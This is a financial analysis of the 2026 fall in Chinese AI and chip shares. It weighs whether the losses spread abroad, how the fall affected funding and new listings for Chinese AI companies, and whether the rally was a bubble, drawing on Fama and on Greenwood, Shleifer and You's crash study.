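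International Business Times attributes China's smaller losses to bargain hunters and state support. Another likely reason is that most of the STAR 50's chipmakers sell to customers in China, so delays to American data centres would cost them little.

Chinese shares had also risen over the previous two days, when shares in South Korean, Taiwanese and Japanese chipmakers were already falling sharply. The Chinese market jumped on 4 November and held up on 5 November despite the chip sell-off elsewhere in Asia, according to Dow Jones' *MÄRKTE ASIEN/Ausverkauf bei Technologie* (2026). In Hong Kong, investors sold makers of AI hardware and bought Chinese internet companies. The Shanghai Composite rose by less than one point between its 27 October close of 3,648.30 and its 6 November close of 3,649.18, while the Nasdaq lost about 6% between late October and 5 November.

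| Index | 27 October | 6 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Composite | −1.3% | −1.1% | −1.2% |
| STAR 50 | −1.5% by midday | −5% at its lowest | −1.6% |
| ChiNext | −3.4% | – | −4.5% |
| Hang Seng | – | about −1% | – |
| Kospi | +3.1% | −8% to −9% | −5% |
| Nikkei | +1.7% | −5% to −6% | – |
| Taiwan | – | more than −8% | – |
| Nasdaq Composite | – | −5.5% (5 November) | −2.4% |

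On 4 December, Seoul shares fell 5% after a report that the American company OpenAI was missing its revenue targets, according to The Korea Herald's *Seoul shares tumble 5% to end 6-day winning streak* (2026). The Nasdaq fell later that day because New York opens hours after Seoul closes, so the order of the two falls could wrongly suggest that the trouble started in South Korea.

### Why did American investors have doubts?

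American investors had plenty of reasons unrelated to China to sell AI shares. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 13% on 29 October, the day after it published its third-quarter results. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value according to *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout* (Miller, 2026), or more than $500 billion according to *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (EconoTimes, 2026). That one-day loss was about as large as the combined loss of all the STAR 50 companies since June.

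Alphabet had spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in the quarter, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash, leaving a gap of about $9 billion to cover from savings or by borrowing. Its cash flow after such spending was negative for the second quarter in a row, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet’s Record Intraday Market-Value Loss Puts AI Mode Monetization in Focus* (2026).

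Demand for Alphabet's services was strong. Revenue at its cloud business grew 103% in a year, and the number of Google searches grew at its fastest pace in five years. But advertising revenue was lower than analysts had expected, and investors doubted how much Google could earn from AI Mode, which answers searches with text written by an AI model. These concerns about advertising have no obvious connection with the price of chip shares in Shanghai.

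Smaller companies, such as the "neoclouds" CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, depend more on borrowing. Shares in both lost at least half their value between the Nasdaq's record on 6 October and 5 November, a larger and much faster fall than the STAR 50's. The Straits Times reports that concerns about their financing had grown since US interest rates rose in late summer.

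Prices of credit default swaps, which compensate the buyer if a company fails to repay its debt, show how worried lenders were. On 5 November, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt for five years cost a record $12.68 a year. Under the common assumption that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, this price implies a chance of about 65% that CoreWeave defaults within five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers also charge extra for taking on risk. The same calculation gives about 12% for the chipmaker Intel, whose price was also a record, at $1.50.

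D'Silva also raises a concern about "circular financing", in which a large technology company invests in an AI developer that spends some of the money on the investor's cloud services. The investor's cloud revenue is real, but part of it could disappear if the company stopped investing.

Results at the two largest American AI developers added to the doubts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the increase in dollars fell from $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million and had promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, 13 times its yearly revenue at the third quarter's pace. It published these figures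 on 2 November, three days before the crash on Wall Street.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had annualised revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that this revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal target and followed a muted response to its latest model, GPT-6.2. The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) attributes the figures to The Wall Street Journal.

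The Nasdaq 100 fell 2.6% on 4 December, to 26,895, but was up 0.6% for the week, according to trend.at's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026). Both OpenAI and Nvidia contributed to the fall. Nvidia faced questions from senators about the suspected diversion of its chips and was expected to miss a deadline for filing its quarterly report.

D'Silva's figure of $64 billion for customers' spending on generative AI in 2026 is too low, because Anthropic and OpenAI alone would take in about $118 billion a year at their autumn pace. That is still about a fifth of the $600 billion D'Silva estimates the industry needs, so the concern about American spending remains, but the gap is smaller than D'Silva suggests.

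### Funds that invest in several countries

Funds that own AI shares in several countries could spread losses from one market to another. Suppose a fund has $300 million in Chinese shares and $700 million in Korean and Taiwanese ones. If the Chinese shares fall 40% and the others hold their value, the fund is worth $880 million. If worried clients then withdraw a tenth of that, and the manager sells a tenth of every holding to pay them, $70 million of the sales will be of Korean and Taiwanese shares.

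Asian funds were still overweight on China in late October, according to HSBC, but foreigners own little of the mainland market. At the end of June they held 3.13 trillion yuan of shares, about $460 billion, through the Hong Kong trading link. Based on Goldman's figures, the mainland and Hong Kong markets together were worth about $18 trillion in October, so those holdings were around 2.5% of the total and a somewhat larger share of the mainland market alone.

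The foreign share of the STAR Market could differ from that figure, because the total covers all industries. But even if foreigners had owned a tenth of the STAR 50, they would have borne about $48 billion of its $480 billion loss, which is less than 2% of what the Nasdaq 100 lost on 5 November.

Fund managers can also have the opposite effect when they sell shares in one country to buy them in another. Foreigners withdrew an estimated $13.5 billion from mainland shares between July and September, and any of that money invested in Korean shares would have supported prices there. On 1 December, when the STAR 50 fell 3.5%, foreign investors bought a net 928 billion won (about $700 million) of Korean shares, according to Lee (2026) in *KOSPI extends 4-day winning streak as strong chip exports lift investor sentiment*. Lee attributes the Korean market's rise to record exports, so these purchases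 may have had nothing to do with China.

### Shared customers and suppliers

American data centres use parts from all over Asia, so a cut in American spending on them would reduce sales in several countries at once. China's exporters depend heavily on this spending. If the 30% of new American capacity that UBS considers at risk never opened, and Innolight's US sales fell in proportion, the company would lose nearly a fifth of its revenue.

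Falls in Chinese AI shares affect foreign markets much less than foreign falls affect Chinese shares. A drop in SMIC's or Cambricon's share price doesn't cancel orders for American or Korean chips. It could eventually hurt foreign suppliers, mainly makers of factory equipment, if Chinese companies raised less money and built fewer factories.

By November, South Korea's Kospi index had lost more than a third of its value since June, but the country's exports show no sign that orders had fallen. Exports exceeded $121.6 billion that month, twice as much as a year before, with chips driving the growth. As in China, investors were paying much less for shares while chip companies were selling more.

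### Cheap Chinese models

Chinese developers affect American companies most directly through the low prices of their open-weight models. The price competition that Schwartz describes, quoting the Financial Times, affects both Chinese and American companies. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made investors wonder whether good models needed so many expensive chips. Nvidia fell 17% on 27 January, losing about $600 billion in market value according to D'Silva. That is more than the STAR 50 lost in its 2026 fall to late October.

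But a Chinese success caused that loss. A crash in China could raise American share prices if it left Chinese developers with less money, because they might then release fewer cheap models, which would help OpenAI and Anthropic. The effect would probably be small, since the best-known Chinese developers are not in the STAR 50, and American companies release open-weight models too. Amazon introduced one called Ergo on 1 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

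The reports attribute OpenAI's flat revenue to the weak response to GPT-6.2, though Chinese price competition may also have contributed. A customer who turned down GPT-6.2 could have moved to Anthropic or Google, kept using an older OpenAI model or switched to a Chinese one, and only the switch to a Chinese model would count as an effect of Chinese competition.

### The mood of investors

Investors may also sell because a crash elsewhere makes them nervous. Reuters described the crash as an "ill omen", which assumes that such nervousness can spread without any business link. We can't measure it directly, but if it spreads, prices elsewhere should fall soon after bad news from China.

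The events of the autumn offer little evidence that losses in China spread to other markets. The Nasdaq set a record after Chinese share prices had fallen for three months, and shares in Seoul and Tokyo rose on 27 October. Reports of the American sell-off in early November attribute it to the elections, data-centre permits, high share prices and borrowing costs rather than to the fall in Shanghai.

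There is more evidence that fear spread from the US to China. Dilin Wu, a strategist at the broker Pepperstone, told International Business Times on 6 November that China could not "completely escape the fallout from Wall Street". The STAR 50's early 5% drop that morning supports this, because most companies in the index had little to lose from American limits on data centres.

### How much of China's fall came from abroad?

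Xinhua dates the effect of foreign technology shares on Chinese ones to early October. ChiNext had already lost about 1,200 points by 28 September, and it lost about 950 more by 26 November. So at least 56% of its fall came before the foreign turmoil that Xinhua describes.

The case is even weaker for the STAR 50. By 19 October the index had lost about 880 points, or 85% of the 1,038 it would lose by 26 November. A week later the Nasdaq was still only 6% below its record. China Economic Review blamed a "global retreat" from AI investment for the pressure on Chinese shares in the week to 19 October. That may be right for that week, but it can't explain the losses in July.

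Problems abroad probably mattered more after that, when ChiNext fell faster than the STAR 50. ChiNext includes the large exporters of optical parts, which would suffer if American companies built fewer data centres. Worries about American AI spending were growing in those weeks, so they match the timing of the fall better than the proposed US ban on optical parts does.

The same pattern appeared on 4 December, when ChiNext lost nearly three times as much as the STAR 50 after the news about OpenAI. Fading state support doesn't explain why exporters such as Innolight did so much worse that day.

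Improving markets abroad may also have helped Chinese shares recover in late November. The Kospi began six days of gains on 26 November, one day before the State Council's statement, and American AI shares were recovering too. But the STAR 50's 15% jump on 27 November was far too large, and too closely timed to the statement, for gains abroad to explain most of it.

Liu Yu, chief economist at Industrial Securities, told Xinhua that China should monitor cross-border risks and use state funds to keep short-term foreign shocks from causing sharp swings. In October the market regulator's chairman, Wu Qing, had promised to monitor both domestic and international risks. Wu's approach fits the dates better, because monitoring foreign markets would have given no warning of the STAR 50's 10% fall on 1 and 2 July.

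### A warning or a local event?

Analysts who treat China as a warning mostly point to high prices. D'Silva writes that the crash offers "a glimpse of what could happen" when hype meets financial reality. David Bahnsen, who runs an American investment firm, told Kiplinger after the fall of 5 November that technology valuations had become "completely disconnected from reality" and were still much too high. He was talking about American shares and reached that conclusion without relying on the Chinese example.

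Analysts interviewed by CNA in late October thought that China's downturn didn't necessarily mean trouble for the global market. They weren't forecasting that other markets were safe. The American crash a week later doesn't prove them wrong, because it had American causes.

Investors were paying more for each unit of profit in the STAR 50 than in the Nasdaq 100. If the STAR 50's price-earnings ratio fell from its late-October level of 100 to 25, with profits unchanged, the index would lose 75%. The Nasdaq 100 would lose about 17% if its ratio fell from 30 to 25. American investors therefore had less to fear from a return to ordinary valuations. A fall in profits was the greater risk for them, because companies such as Alphabet were spending more on AI than their operations brought in.

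Whether or not losses spread across borders, American investors can learn from China and South Korea that strong growth in revenue or profits doesn't protect investors who have paid for even stronger growth. Profits at the STAR 50's companies more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026, and South Korea's chip exports were still soaring in November, but shares in both countries lost over a third of their value. Alphabet's shareholders learned the same lesson in October.

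American investors were still divided in December. On 1 December, after several days of gains, the technology analyst Luke Lango told Xinhua that "sellers are running out of ammunition". On 4 December, the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,186.78, slightly below its level after the crash of 5 November.

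## Does the fall slow China's AI development?

When a company's share price falls, it keeps the money it has already raised by selling shares. By mid-October CXMT's shares were 27% below their post-listing peak, according to Free Press Journal, but the company could still use the 57.9 billion yuan it had raised in July. Unitree raised about 6.1 billion yuan in August, enough to fund about twelve years of research and development at its third-quarter rate of spending.

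The fall matters more to companies that still need to raise money. Listing their shares became much harder between July and early December, though this was partly due to officials and an anti-corruption investigation. The largest AI developers don't depend on new share sales.

### How share prices affect laboratories and factories

A company that wants to raise 5 billion yuan has to give up 10% of its ownership if investors think it will be worth 50 billion after the sale, and 17% if they think it will be worth 30 billion. At the lower valuation, the founders may decide to wait for a better price, and hire fewer engineers or order fewer chips in the meantime.

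The effect is smaller for a company that is already listed and very valuable. To raise 10 billion yuan at its late-October share price, Cambricon would have had to issue new shares equal to about 1.6% of its existing ones, compared with about 1.1% in June.

Share prices also affect companies that are years away from listing. Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and usually have to pay back their own investors after about ten years. Most hope to sell those stakes after the companies list on a stock market. If listings stop, the funds get their money back later and have less to put into new companies.

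A long delay in listing could also force some companies to return money they have already raised. TMTPost's *港股IPO大撤单* describes an agreement between Shanghai Yinjia Electronics and its investors, who valued the company at 2.78 billion yuan in June. Yinjia first applied to list on 27 September. If it doesn't list within 24 months of that date, the investors regain the right to make it buy back their shares.

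Many technology companies pay staff partly in shares or options. An option to buy a share at 100 yuan is worth using when the price is 150, but not after the price has fallen 40% to 90. The company may then have to offer higher salaries to keep its engineers.

### New listings in Shanghai and Shenzhen

Companies raised $37 billion in mainland listings from January to mid-October 2026, the most in three years, and more than a third of it went to technology companies, Free Press Journal reports. CXMT and Unitree account for about a quarter of the $37 billion, and both sold their shares after the STAR 50 had peaked. CXMT's sale broke the STAR Market record that SMIC set in 2020, according to *CXMT debuts with record A-share IPO, boosting confidence in China’s semiconductor capabilities* (Ma and Tao, 2026).

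The market for new listings then cooled. Yicai Global's *China’s IPO Market Cools in Second Half Amid Tighter Scrutiny* reports that the mainland exchanges accepted six applications between July and early November, down from 242 in the first half of the year. That comparison exaggerates the change, because companies usually hurry to apply by the end of June, before their previous year's accounts become too old to use.

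Approvals are a better guide. The exchanges' committees approved 39 companies in May and June and another 39 in the following four months, so the monthly rate halved. They were no stricter in the later period, when they approved 39 of the 40 companies they reviewed.

The exchanges or the regulator also ended more listing applications, with 43 ended between July and early November compared with 32 in the first half of the year. Many of the 43 companies make chips. Tian Lihui, a finance researcher at Nankai University, told Yicai Global that some applicants' earnings no longer met the listing requirements, and that chip companies were struggling with excess inventories. Memory chips can be scarce while other kinds pile up, so these inventories don't necessarily contradict the shortage that CXMT described to investors. If Tian is right, some of these listings would have failed even if share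 prices had held up.

The regulator may also have halted listings deliberately. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that the CSRC had privately told investment banks to pause new listings until the market recovered (Reuters, *China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs, FT reports*, 2026). The newspaper cited three people who knew about the discussions, but Reuters could not verify the story. Such a pause would support existing shares but hurt companies waiting to list.

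The report said the CSRC had also suspended large share sales by existing shareholders. That would affect venture investors directly. Moore Threads and MetaX listed in December 2025, and many of their early investors would normally have been free to sell a year later.

### New listings in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, the main difficulty was finding buyers for shares. TMTPost counts five companies that postponed their listings between mid-September and early November, shortly before they were due to start trading. Only one, Weiyi Zhizao (微亿智造), which makes AI systems and robots for factories, is mainly an AI company. The other four work in banking software, waste treatment, tourism and pharmaceuticals.

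Weiyi Zhizao postponed its listing on 25 October, three days before its planned debut. Its only cornerstone investor, a large buyer that commits to a purchase before the sale opens, had promised just HK$15.7 million, about $2 million. Small investors had ordered about 32 times the shares on offer to them, but an offering also needs demand from institutions. The tourism company had to postpone because institutions didn't buy their full allotment, even though small investors had ordered 3,064 times theirs.

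Dongshan Precision, which makes circuit boards and optical parts, was selling shares at the same time as Weiyi Zhizao. Its 20 cornerstone investors bought $680 million of shares, about half of the offering, so the company raised roughly $1.4 billion. It had to set its price about 7.5% below the maximum it had proposed, and the shares still fell on their first day of trading.

| Company | Business | Where and when | What happened |
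|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Memory chips | Shanghai, 27 July | Raised 57.9 billion yuan |
| Unitree | Robots | Shanghai, 19 August | Raised about 6.1 billion yuan |
| Dongshan Precision | Circuit boards, optical parts | Hong Kong, October | Raised roughly $1.4 billion at a reduced price |
| ESWIN Computing | Chips | Hong Kong, October | Listed, but fell on its first day |
| Weiyi Zhizao | AI and robots for factories | Hong Kong, 28 October | Postponed |
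| StepFun | AI models | Hong Kong, no date set | Reportedly suspended its plans by 4 December |
| Infinigence | Computing systems for AI | Hong Kong, no date set | Reportedly suspended its plans by 4 December |

Buyers had good reason to be careful. In the third quarter, 45.2% of new shares in Hong Kong fell below their offer price, according to the broker CITIC Securities, and the median first-day gain was zero. Of the 20 most recent listings, 15 were trading below their offer price on 4 November. But at least three of the other five companies make robots or robot parts, so investors hadn't turned against the whole industry.

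No ordinary company applied to list in Hong Kong for the first time between 29 September and 9 November, compared with 141 in the first quarter. The queue already had 386 applicants on 10 October. The accounting firm Deloitte estimated that clearing it would take three to four years at the 2026 pace, but Yinjia has only two years.

### Was Hong Hao right?

Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management told Reuters in late October that the fall would "put a stop" to many companies' attempts to list. Four of the five Hong Kong postponements had already happened when Reuters published the remark, and mainland approvals had slowed over the summer.

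Listings also continued afterwards, though Hong was right that many companies would have to wait. Seven companies were due to start trading in Hong Kong from the second week of November. At least four were in the chip business, including Denglin, which designs AI chips. The first of the seven, an energy-storage company, opened 115% above its offer price.

The best-known AI companies to suspend their listing plans seem to have done so because of an anti-corruption investigation rather than the fall in share prices. On 4 December the Taiwanese financial news site Anue, citing Reuters, reported that StepFun and Infinigence had halted preparations to list in Hong Kong after the fall from power of Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai. Regulators were extending the investigation to technology investments that Chen had supported. Both companies might have hesitated in such a weak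 market anyway, but higher share prices alone would not have removed this obstacle.

### Which companies need the stock market?

Zhipu and MiniMax still depend on investors to cover their losses, but both are listed in Hong Kong and can sell more shares there.

Moore Threads and MetaX also use more cash than they take in. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan when it listed, and its operations used 3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, the money from the listing would last nearly two years. MetaX raised about 4.2 billion and used 1.3 billion over the same period, so its money would last almost two and a half years. Loans or other savings could extend these periods, while new investments would shorten them. A pause of a few months in share sales shouldn't force either company to cancel a chip, but one that lasted until late 2027 might.

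CXMT now needs the stock market much less, because it made a profit of more than 131 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, over twice what it raised in its record listing. More money also can't quickly solve all of its problems. According to China Money Network's *CXMT Shares Debut in Shanghai Following Asia's Largest IPO of 2026* (2026), analysts thought its competitive disadvantage against Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could limit its sales of memory for AI.

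The biggest Chinese developers mostly pay for AI with profits from other businesses: online shopping at Alibaba, games and advertising at Tencent, and advertising at ByteDance, the private company behind TikTok. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times what CXMT raised. A fall in Alibaba's share price doesn't reduce the profits that pay for this, but a long slump in Chinese consumer spending could.

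Moonshot and StepFun have relied on private investors. In May, StepFun was close to completing a round of about $2.5 billion, its second of the year, with money from Tencent and the Hong Kong government's investment company, according to Anue. StepFun's two rounds together came to more than 20 billion yuan, over three times what Unitree raised by listing. Moonshot had recently raised $2 billion. Both developers therefore had plenty of cash when the crash began, but these deals aren't evidence of whether investors would still pay as much after it.

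Private companies also had fewer potential investors. In April, Anue cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese officials had told several technology companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. If developers struggle to raise money from both foreign funds and the stock market, they will depend more on companies such as Tencent and on the state.

At least some corporate investors were still spending in the autumn. On 28 October the battery maker Sunwoda gave up its plan to list in Hong Kong and announced that an investment company belonging to the phone maker Xiaomi would put 1.7 billion yuan into Sunwoda's car battery subsidiary. Sunwoda isn't an AI company, but the deal shows that a business can still raise money after a failed listing.

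### Has technical work slowed down?

Chinese developers kept releasing products after share prices started falling. On 13 July, StepFun introduced a phone called the STEPX Neo, a personal agent called Amoo, and an operating system built around AI agents. By mid-October, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both had more than 2 trillion parameters.

This is only weak evidence that the crash did no harm, because developers pay for much of the work long before a release. StepFun, for example, must have designed its phone before the end of June. If a shortage of money slowed research in the autumn of 2026, the effect would be more likely to appear in the models of 2027, or before then in smaller chip orders and fewer job offers.

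Developers can also give up on the most advanced models for reasons unrelated to the stock market. 01.AI, founded by Lee Kai-fu, has turned to tools that help companies make decisions. *01.AI targets Hong Kong IPO in 2027 with enterprise AI pivot* (Chang, 2026) reported this on 23 July, only three weeks into the crash, when 01.AI still planned to list in 2027.

### Households

The losses probably had a small effect on overall household spending. In a 2019 survey of urban households by China's central bank, shares made up about 6% of financial assets, which made up about a fifth of all assets, so shares were a little over 1% of total assets. That percentage had probably risen by the 2026 peak, and some families held far more of their wealth in shares.

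If households bore a third of the $2.4 trillion fall in mainland share values and cut their spending by $3 for every $100 they lost, they would spend about $24 billion less, or roughly 0.3% of their annual spending.

The losses may have a larger effect on investors' willingness to buy shares. The Reuters analysis reprinted by The Straits Times reports that frustration over the losses has driven many investors into safer assets. Beijing had wanted household savings to help pay for AI, and people who lost money on chip shares may not want to buy new ones.

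### How much does the loss of funding matter?

Analysts interviewed by CNA thought the downturn did not necessarily mean trouble for China's AI ambitions. The way the largest companies pay for AI and the shortage of chips both support this view. SMIC's factories were nearly full, so a developer with another billion yuan might have had to outbid a rival for chips, which would not have increased the number China could produce.

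By contrast, Free Press Journal argues that the sell-off could disrupt AI companies' financing, because high interest rates abroad make them prefer selling shares to borrowing. Borrowing is also harder for a company without profits, which has to pay interest whether or not its next model sells. New factories would eventually ease the chip shortage, but only if their owners can raise the money to build them.

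The two views fit different companies. Alibaba, Tencent and CXMT can keep investing for years without selling shares. A young chip designer that planned to list in 2026 may have to accept a lower valuation from private investors, sell itself to a larger company or shrink. If many are in that position, China could keep its leading AI models but have fewer companies able to challenge the established ones.

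## Was it a bubble, and has it burst?

A share price can fall by 40% without there having been a bubble, because new information can lower the fair price. Suppose investors think a chip designer has an even chance of becoming China's main supplier. Its shares will be worth 200 yuan each if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, so a fair price is 100 yuan. If a rival then releases a better chip and the chance of success drops to 30%, the fair price drops to 60 yuan.

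Calling the 2026 rally a bubble therefore requires evidence that prices in June were too high given what investors could have known then. Worse prospects for the next year or two don't explain the fall, because forecasts of the STAR 50 companies' profits seem to have risen while the index fell. Investors may still have changed their expectations for the distant future, which greatly affect the prices of expensive shares. If investors expect profits to grow at a constant rate forever, lowering that rate by 1.25 percentage points would halve a price of 80 times forecast earnings.

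### Fama's objection

The economist Eugene Fama, who shared the Nobel prize in 2013, doubts that share prices have bubbles. He defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". If nobody can predict which rallies will end in a crash, calling some of them bubbles is only hindsight. Fama's main evidence is that shares which have risen a lot don't, on average, earn unusually low returns afterwards. The economist Robert Shiller warned about high American share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell.

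Forecasts made near the peak of the Chinese rally show how hard prediction is. On 29 June, the day before the STAR 50 peaked, TechCentral.ie reported that the fund Wealspring thought a crash could be imminent. Another Chinese fund manager, Shanghai Banxia, believed the triggers for a crash were already present, including slower revenue growth at Anthropic. That day, Zhang reported that banks expected Chinese shares to keep rising. The pessimists were right about Chinese shares, but they were warning about AI shares worldwide, and the Nasdaq kept setting records until October.

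The fall was no easier to judge once it had started. On 15 July, when the STAR 50 had lost more than 10%, *Chinese AI stock trade remains intact despite 10% correction, Fed jitters* (Zhang, 2026) reported that strong AI earnings and foreign interest in Chinese assets could make the drop short-lived. Earnings were strong, but the index kept falling for another four months.

### How often do steep rallies end in a crash?

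*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested Fama's claim on American industries, using share prices from 1926 to 2014. The paper looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to be up by at least 50% over five years, to exclude recoveries from a slump. It found 40 such rallies. In 21 of them, the shares crashed within the next two years, meaning they fell at least 40% from a peak.

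They then repeated the test on broader sectors in 31 other countries and found 107 rallies, of which 53 ended in a crash. The table shows how the risk of a crash grew with the size of the rally.

| Rise over two years, both in total and beyond the market's | US industries that crashed | Sectors abroad that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period, whatever the rise | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
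| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% (of 15 rallies) | 67% (of 51 rallies) |

Fama was right about average returns. After doubling, the American industries gained another 7% on average in the next year and lost that gain in the second, about the same as the market. The industries that didn't crash gained 46% over those two years, which offset the losses of those that did. Even when a crash came, prices first rose another 30% on average. An investor who correctly identified a dangerous rally and sold at once would therefore have missed large gains.

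But after prices doubled, a crash was almost four times as likely as usual. Large further gains were much less common, with only 18% of the American industries returning at least 40% more than a safe investment over the next two years.

Rallies that ended badly also tended to differ from the others beforehand. Share prices had become more volatile, more companies had issued new shares, young companies had risen faster than old ones, and more of the rise had come towards the end. In the American data, heavy trading didn't help to predict a crash, because it was just as common in rallies that didn't crash. Fast sales growth didn't help to distinguish the two groups either.

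Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017) points out that the sample is small. It contains fewer than 40 independent cases, because several of the 40 rallies belonged to the same boom. Four, for example, were part of the technology boom of the late 1990s. The economists also tested eleven possible warning signs, so one or two could have seemed to work by chance, but the four signs above passed a statistical correction for this.

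Advisor Perspectives also notes that Fama rejected only attempts to identify bubbles from past prices. Finding that new share issues help predict a crash doesn't contradict his position. The link between steep rises and crashes challenges it more directly, because it relies on past prices alone.

### Does the STAR 50 fit the pattern?

The STAR 50 rose by about 210% from the end of June 2024, when it was at about 710, to its peak two years later. The Shanghai Composite rose by about 38% over the same period. That puts the STAR 50 in the group with the steepest rallies, in which 80% of US cases and 67% of cases elsewhere crashed.

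However, the rally fails the five-year test. The index was at about 1,590 in mid-2021, so it had gained only about 39% in five years, less than the 50% that Greenwood and colleagues required. The STAR 50 had lost more than half its value between 2021 and 2024, and much of the later rise made up that loss, but the last 600 points or so took the index well above its mid-2021 level.

The STAR 50 is also a stock index, not an industry, and an index of all Chinese chip companies might have given a different result. The percentages in the table are therefore a rough guide to the risk in June 2026.

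Most of the warning signs were present. The index gained about 41% in the first of the two years, then more than doubled in the second, rising about 75% in the last three months. Many new companies were listing, and some of the youngest, such as Moore Threads and MetaX, had risen the most. Daily swings were also large in June. The heavy trading in AI shares that Goldman Sachs reported is weaker evidence, because trading volume did little to help predict crashes in the American study.

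An investor who knew this research could reasonably have thought in late June that a crash was more likely than not, but could not have used it to predict when. American rallies that crashed had peaked, on average, five or six months after meeting the test, and some had continued for much longer. German technology shares first met it in March 1998 and peaked 23 months later.

Buyers may have been rational even though a crash was a foreseeable risk. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that investors may sensibly raise their estimates of a new industry's value as good news arrives, until they learn something disappointing. Calling the rally a bubble in the usual sense also requires signs that people were buying mainly to resell.

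Those signs of a bubble are strongest for new listings. Unitree's shares opened at about 1,600 times the previous year's profit, and they rose by two-thirds over seven trading days in October without important company news. The signs are weaker for Cambricon, whose price in October was defensible if the company met its own sales target.

### Fund managers and banks disagree

Three of the fund managers Reuters quoted in October saw a bubble, but for different reasons. Dong Baozhen in Beijing thought a rally that began with hopes of economic stimulus had turned into speculation. Wang Zhuo of Shanghai Zhuozhu Investment Management expected a price war to destroy the profits investors were counting on. Leo Wang of Qianchuang Capital blamed the emphasis on technology companies' weight in the main indexes for drawing money into a few industries and away from the rest.

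Wang Zhuo's argument is the easiest to test, because a price war would show up in company accounts. By late October there was little sign of one among makers of AI chips, some of which were raising prices. Wang also told Reuters that "all bubbles inevitably burst". That claim is hard to disprove, because people rarely agree that a rally was a bubble until it crashes.

Goldman Sachs did not think Chinese AI shares as a whole were in a bubble, though it saw signs of overheating in chip shares. It was optimistic partly because Chinese companies' AI business was growing, and in October it recommended dozens of their shares. William Bratton of BNP Paribas Securities thought the fall had created opportunities for careful buyers.

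Bratton and Dong could both be right. Dong was explaining how prices had become so high, while Bratton was judging them after a large fall, when shares that had been in a bubble could have become a bargain. Goldman and the fund managers disagree more directly, though their disagreement depends partly on which shares they mean. Goldman's list of AI companies includes carmakers and battery makers, whose shares were much cheaper relative to profits than those of chip designers.

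All of them have a commercial interest in the market:

- **Fund managers** earn fees from clients. A manager who avoided AI shares during the rally has to explain why those clients missed the gains, and calling the rally a bubble is a good explanation. A manager who wants to buy later also benefits if prices fall further. Reuters did not report which shares the three managers' funds held.
- **Goldman Sachs and BNP Paribas** earn commissions when clients trade and fees when companies sell new shares. They have more to gain from interest in Chinese shares than from advice to stay away.

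These interests are a reason to check the arguments, but not to dismiss them. Goldman's record is also a reason for some caution, because it recommended Chinese AI shares in early July, just as the fall began.

### What would count as a burst?

A bubble has burst if prices have fallen a long way, stayed low and returned to levels that expected earnings can justify. The STAR 50 clearly meets the first condition. At its low on 26 November, it was 47% below its peak, more than the 40% fall that Greenwood and colleagues call a crash. ChiNext had fallen by slightly more than half from its record on 25 June. The CSI 300 had lost only 23%, so the market as a whole had not crashed by that definition.

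It is too early to know whether the low prices will last. The STAR 50 rallied in August but had lost another 35% by 26 November, so a few good days are poor evidence of a lasting recovery. The index gained 2.9% in the week to 17 August, helped by strong earnings at chip companies, according to China Economic Review, which took the gain as a sign that investors were still willing to pay for technologies that Beijing favours. That left the index only 19% below its peak, so it was no longer in a bear market by the usual definition.

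The jump of 27 November was much larger, and on 30 November the STAR 50 closed about 22% above its low. Some investors call any rise of at least 20% a bull market, and by that definition a bull market had begun after two trading days. By 4 December the gain had shrunk to 16%.

Assessments after the jump were cautiously hopeful, but most relied on price movements or government action. In a 30 November article linked from 第一财经's *科创50指数跌超3%* (2026), market insiders saw the large rise on heavy trading as confirmation that shares had reached a temporary low. The STAR 50 index fell 3.5% the next day. Experts Liu interviewed for a state newspaper expected the government's measures to restore confidence.

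Some more sceptical institutions warned on the day of the jump that state buying alone could not sustain a rise, and that a lasting recovery would need better economic fundamentals, according to 中财网's *国家队强势护盘 A股大涨4%创两年最大涨幅* (2026). But profits at STAR 50 companies had already been growing quickly while prices fell, so good results may not be enough.

### Have valuations returned to normal?

The STAR 50 does not yet meet the third condition. Its price-earnings ratio was still about 100 in late October and 86 in mid-November, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100 in October. Even compared with its own history, in which it has often been expensive, the index was not cheap in early October. Its ratio was then about 120, higher than on 79% of past trading days, according to 中财网.

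This makes it hard to claim that the bubble had "already burst". Reuters used the peak price-to-earnings ratio of almost 250 as evidence of a bubble. If a very high ratio is enough to prove a bubble, shares at 100 times earnings were still in one, and it had only partly burst. If fast profit growth could justify a ratio of 100, the ratio of 250 needs a closer look too, because it later fell partly through rising profits rather than falling prices.

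ChiNext looks more like a bubble that has fully burst. By 27 November its ratio had fallen to 25, slightly below the Nasdaq's. But ChiNext had been much less expensive than the STAR 50, so the case that it was a bubble is weaker. Its low ratio may partly reflect doubts about whether exporters can keep their American customers.

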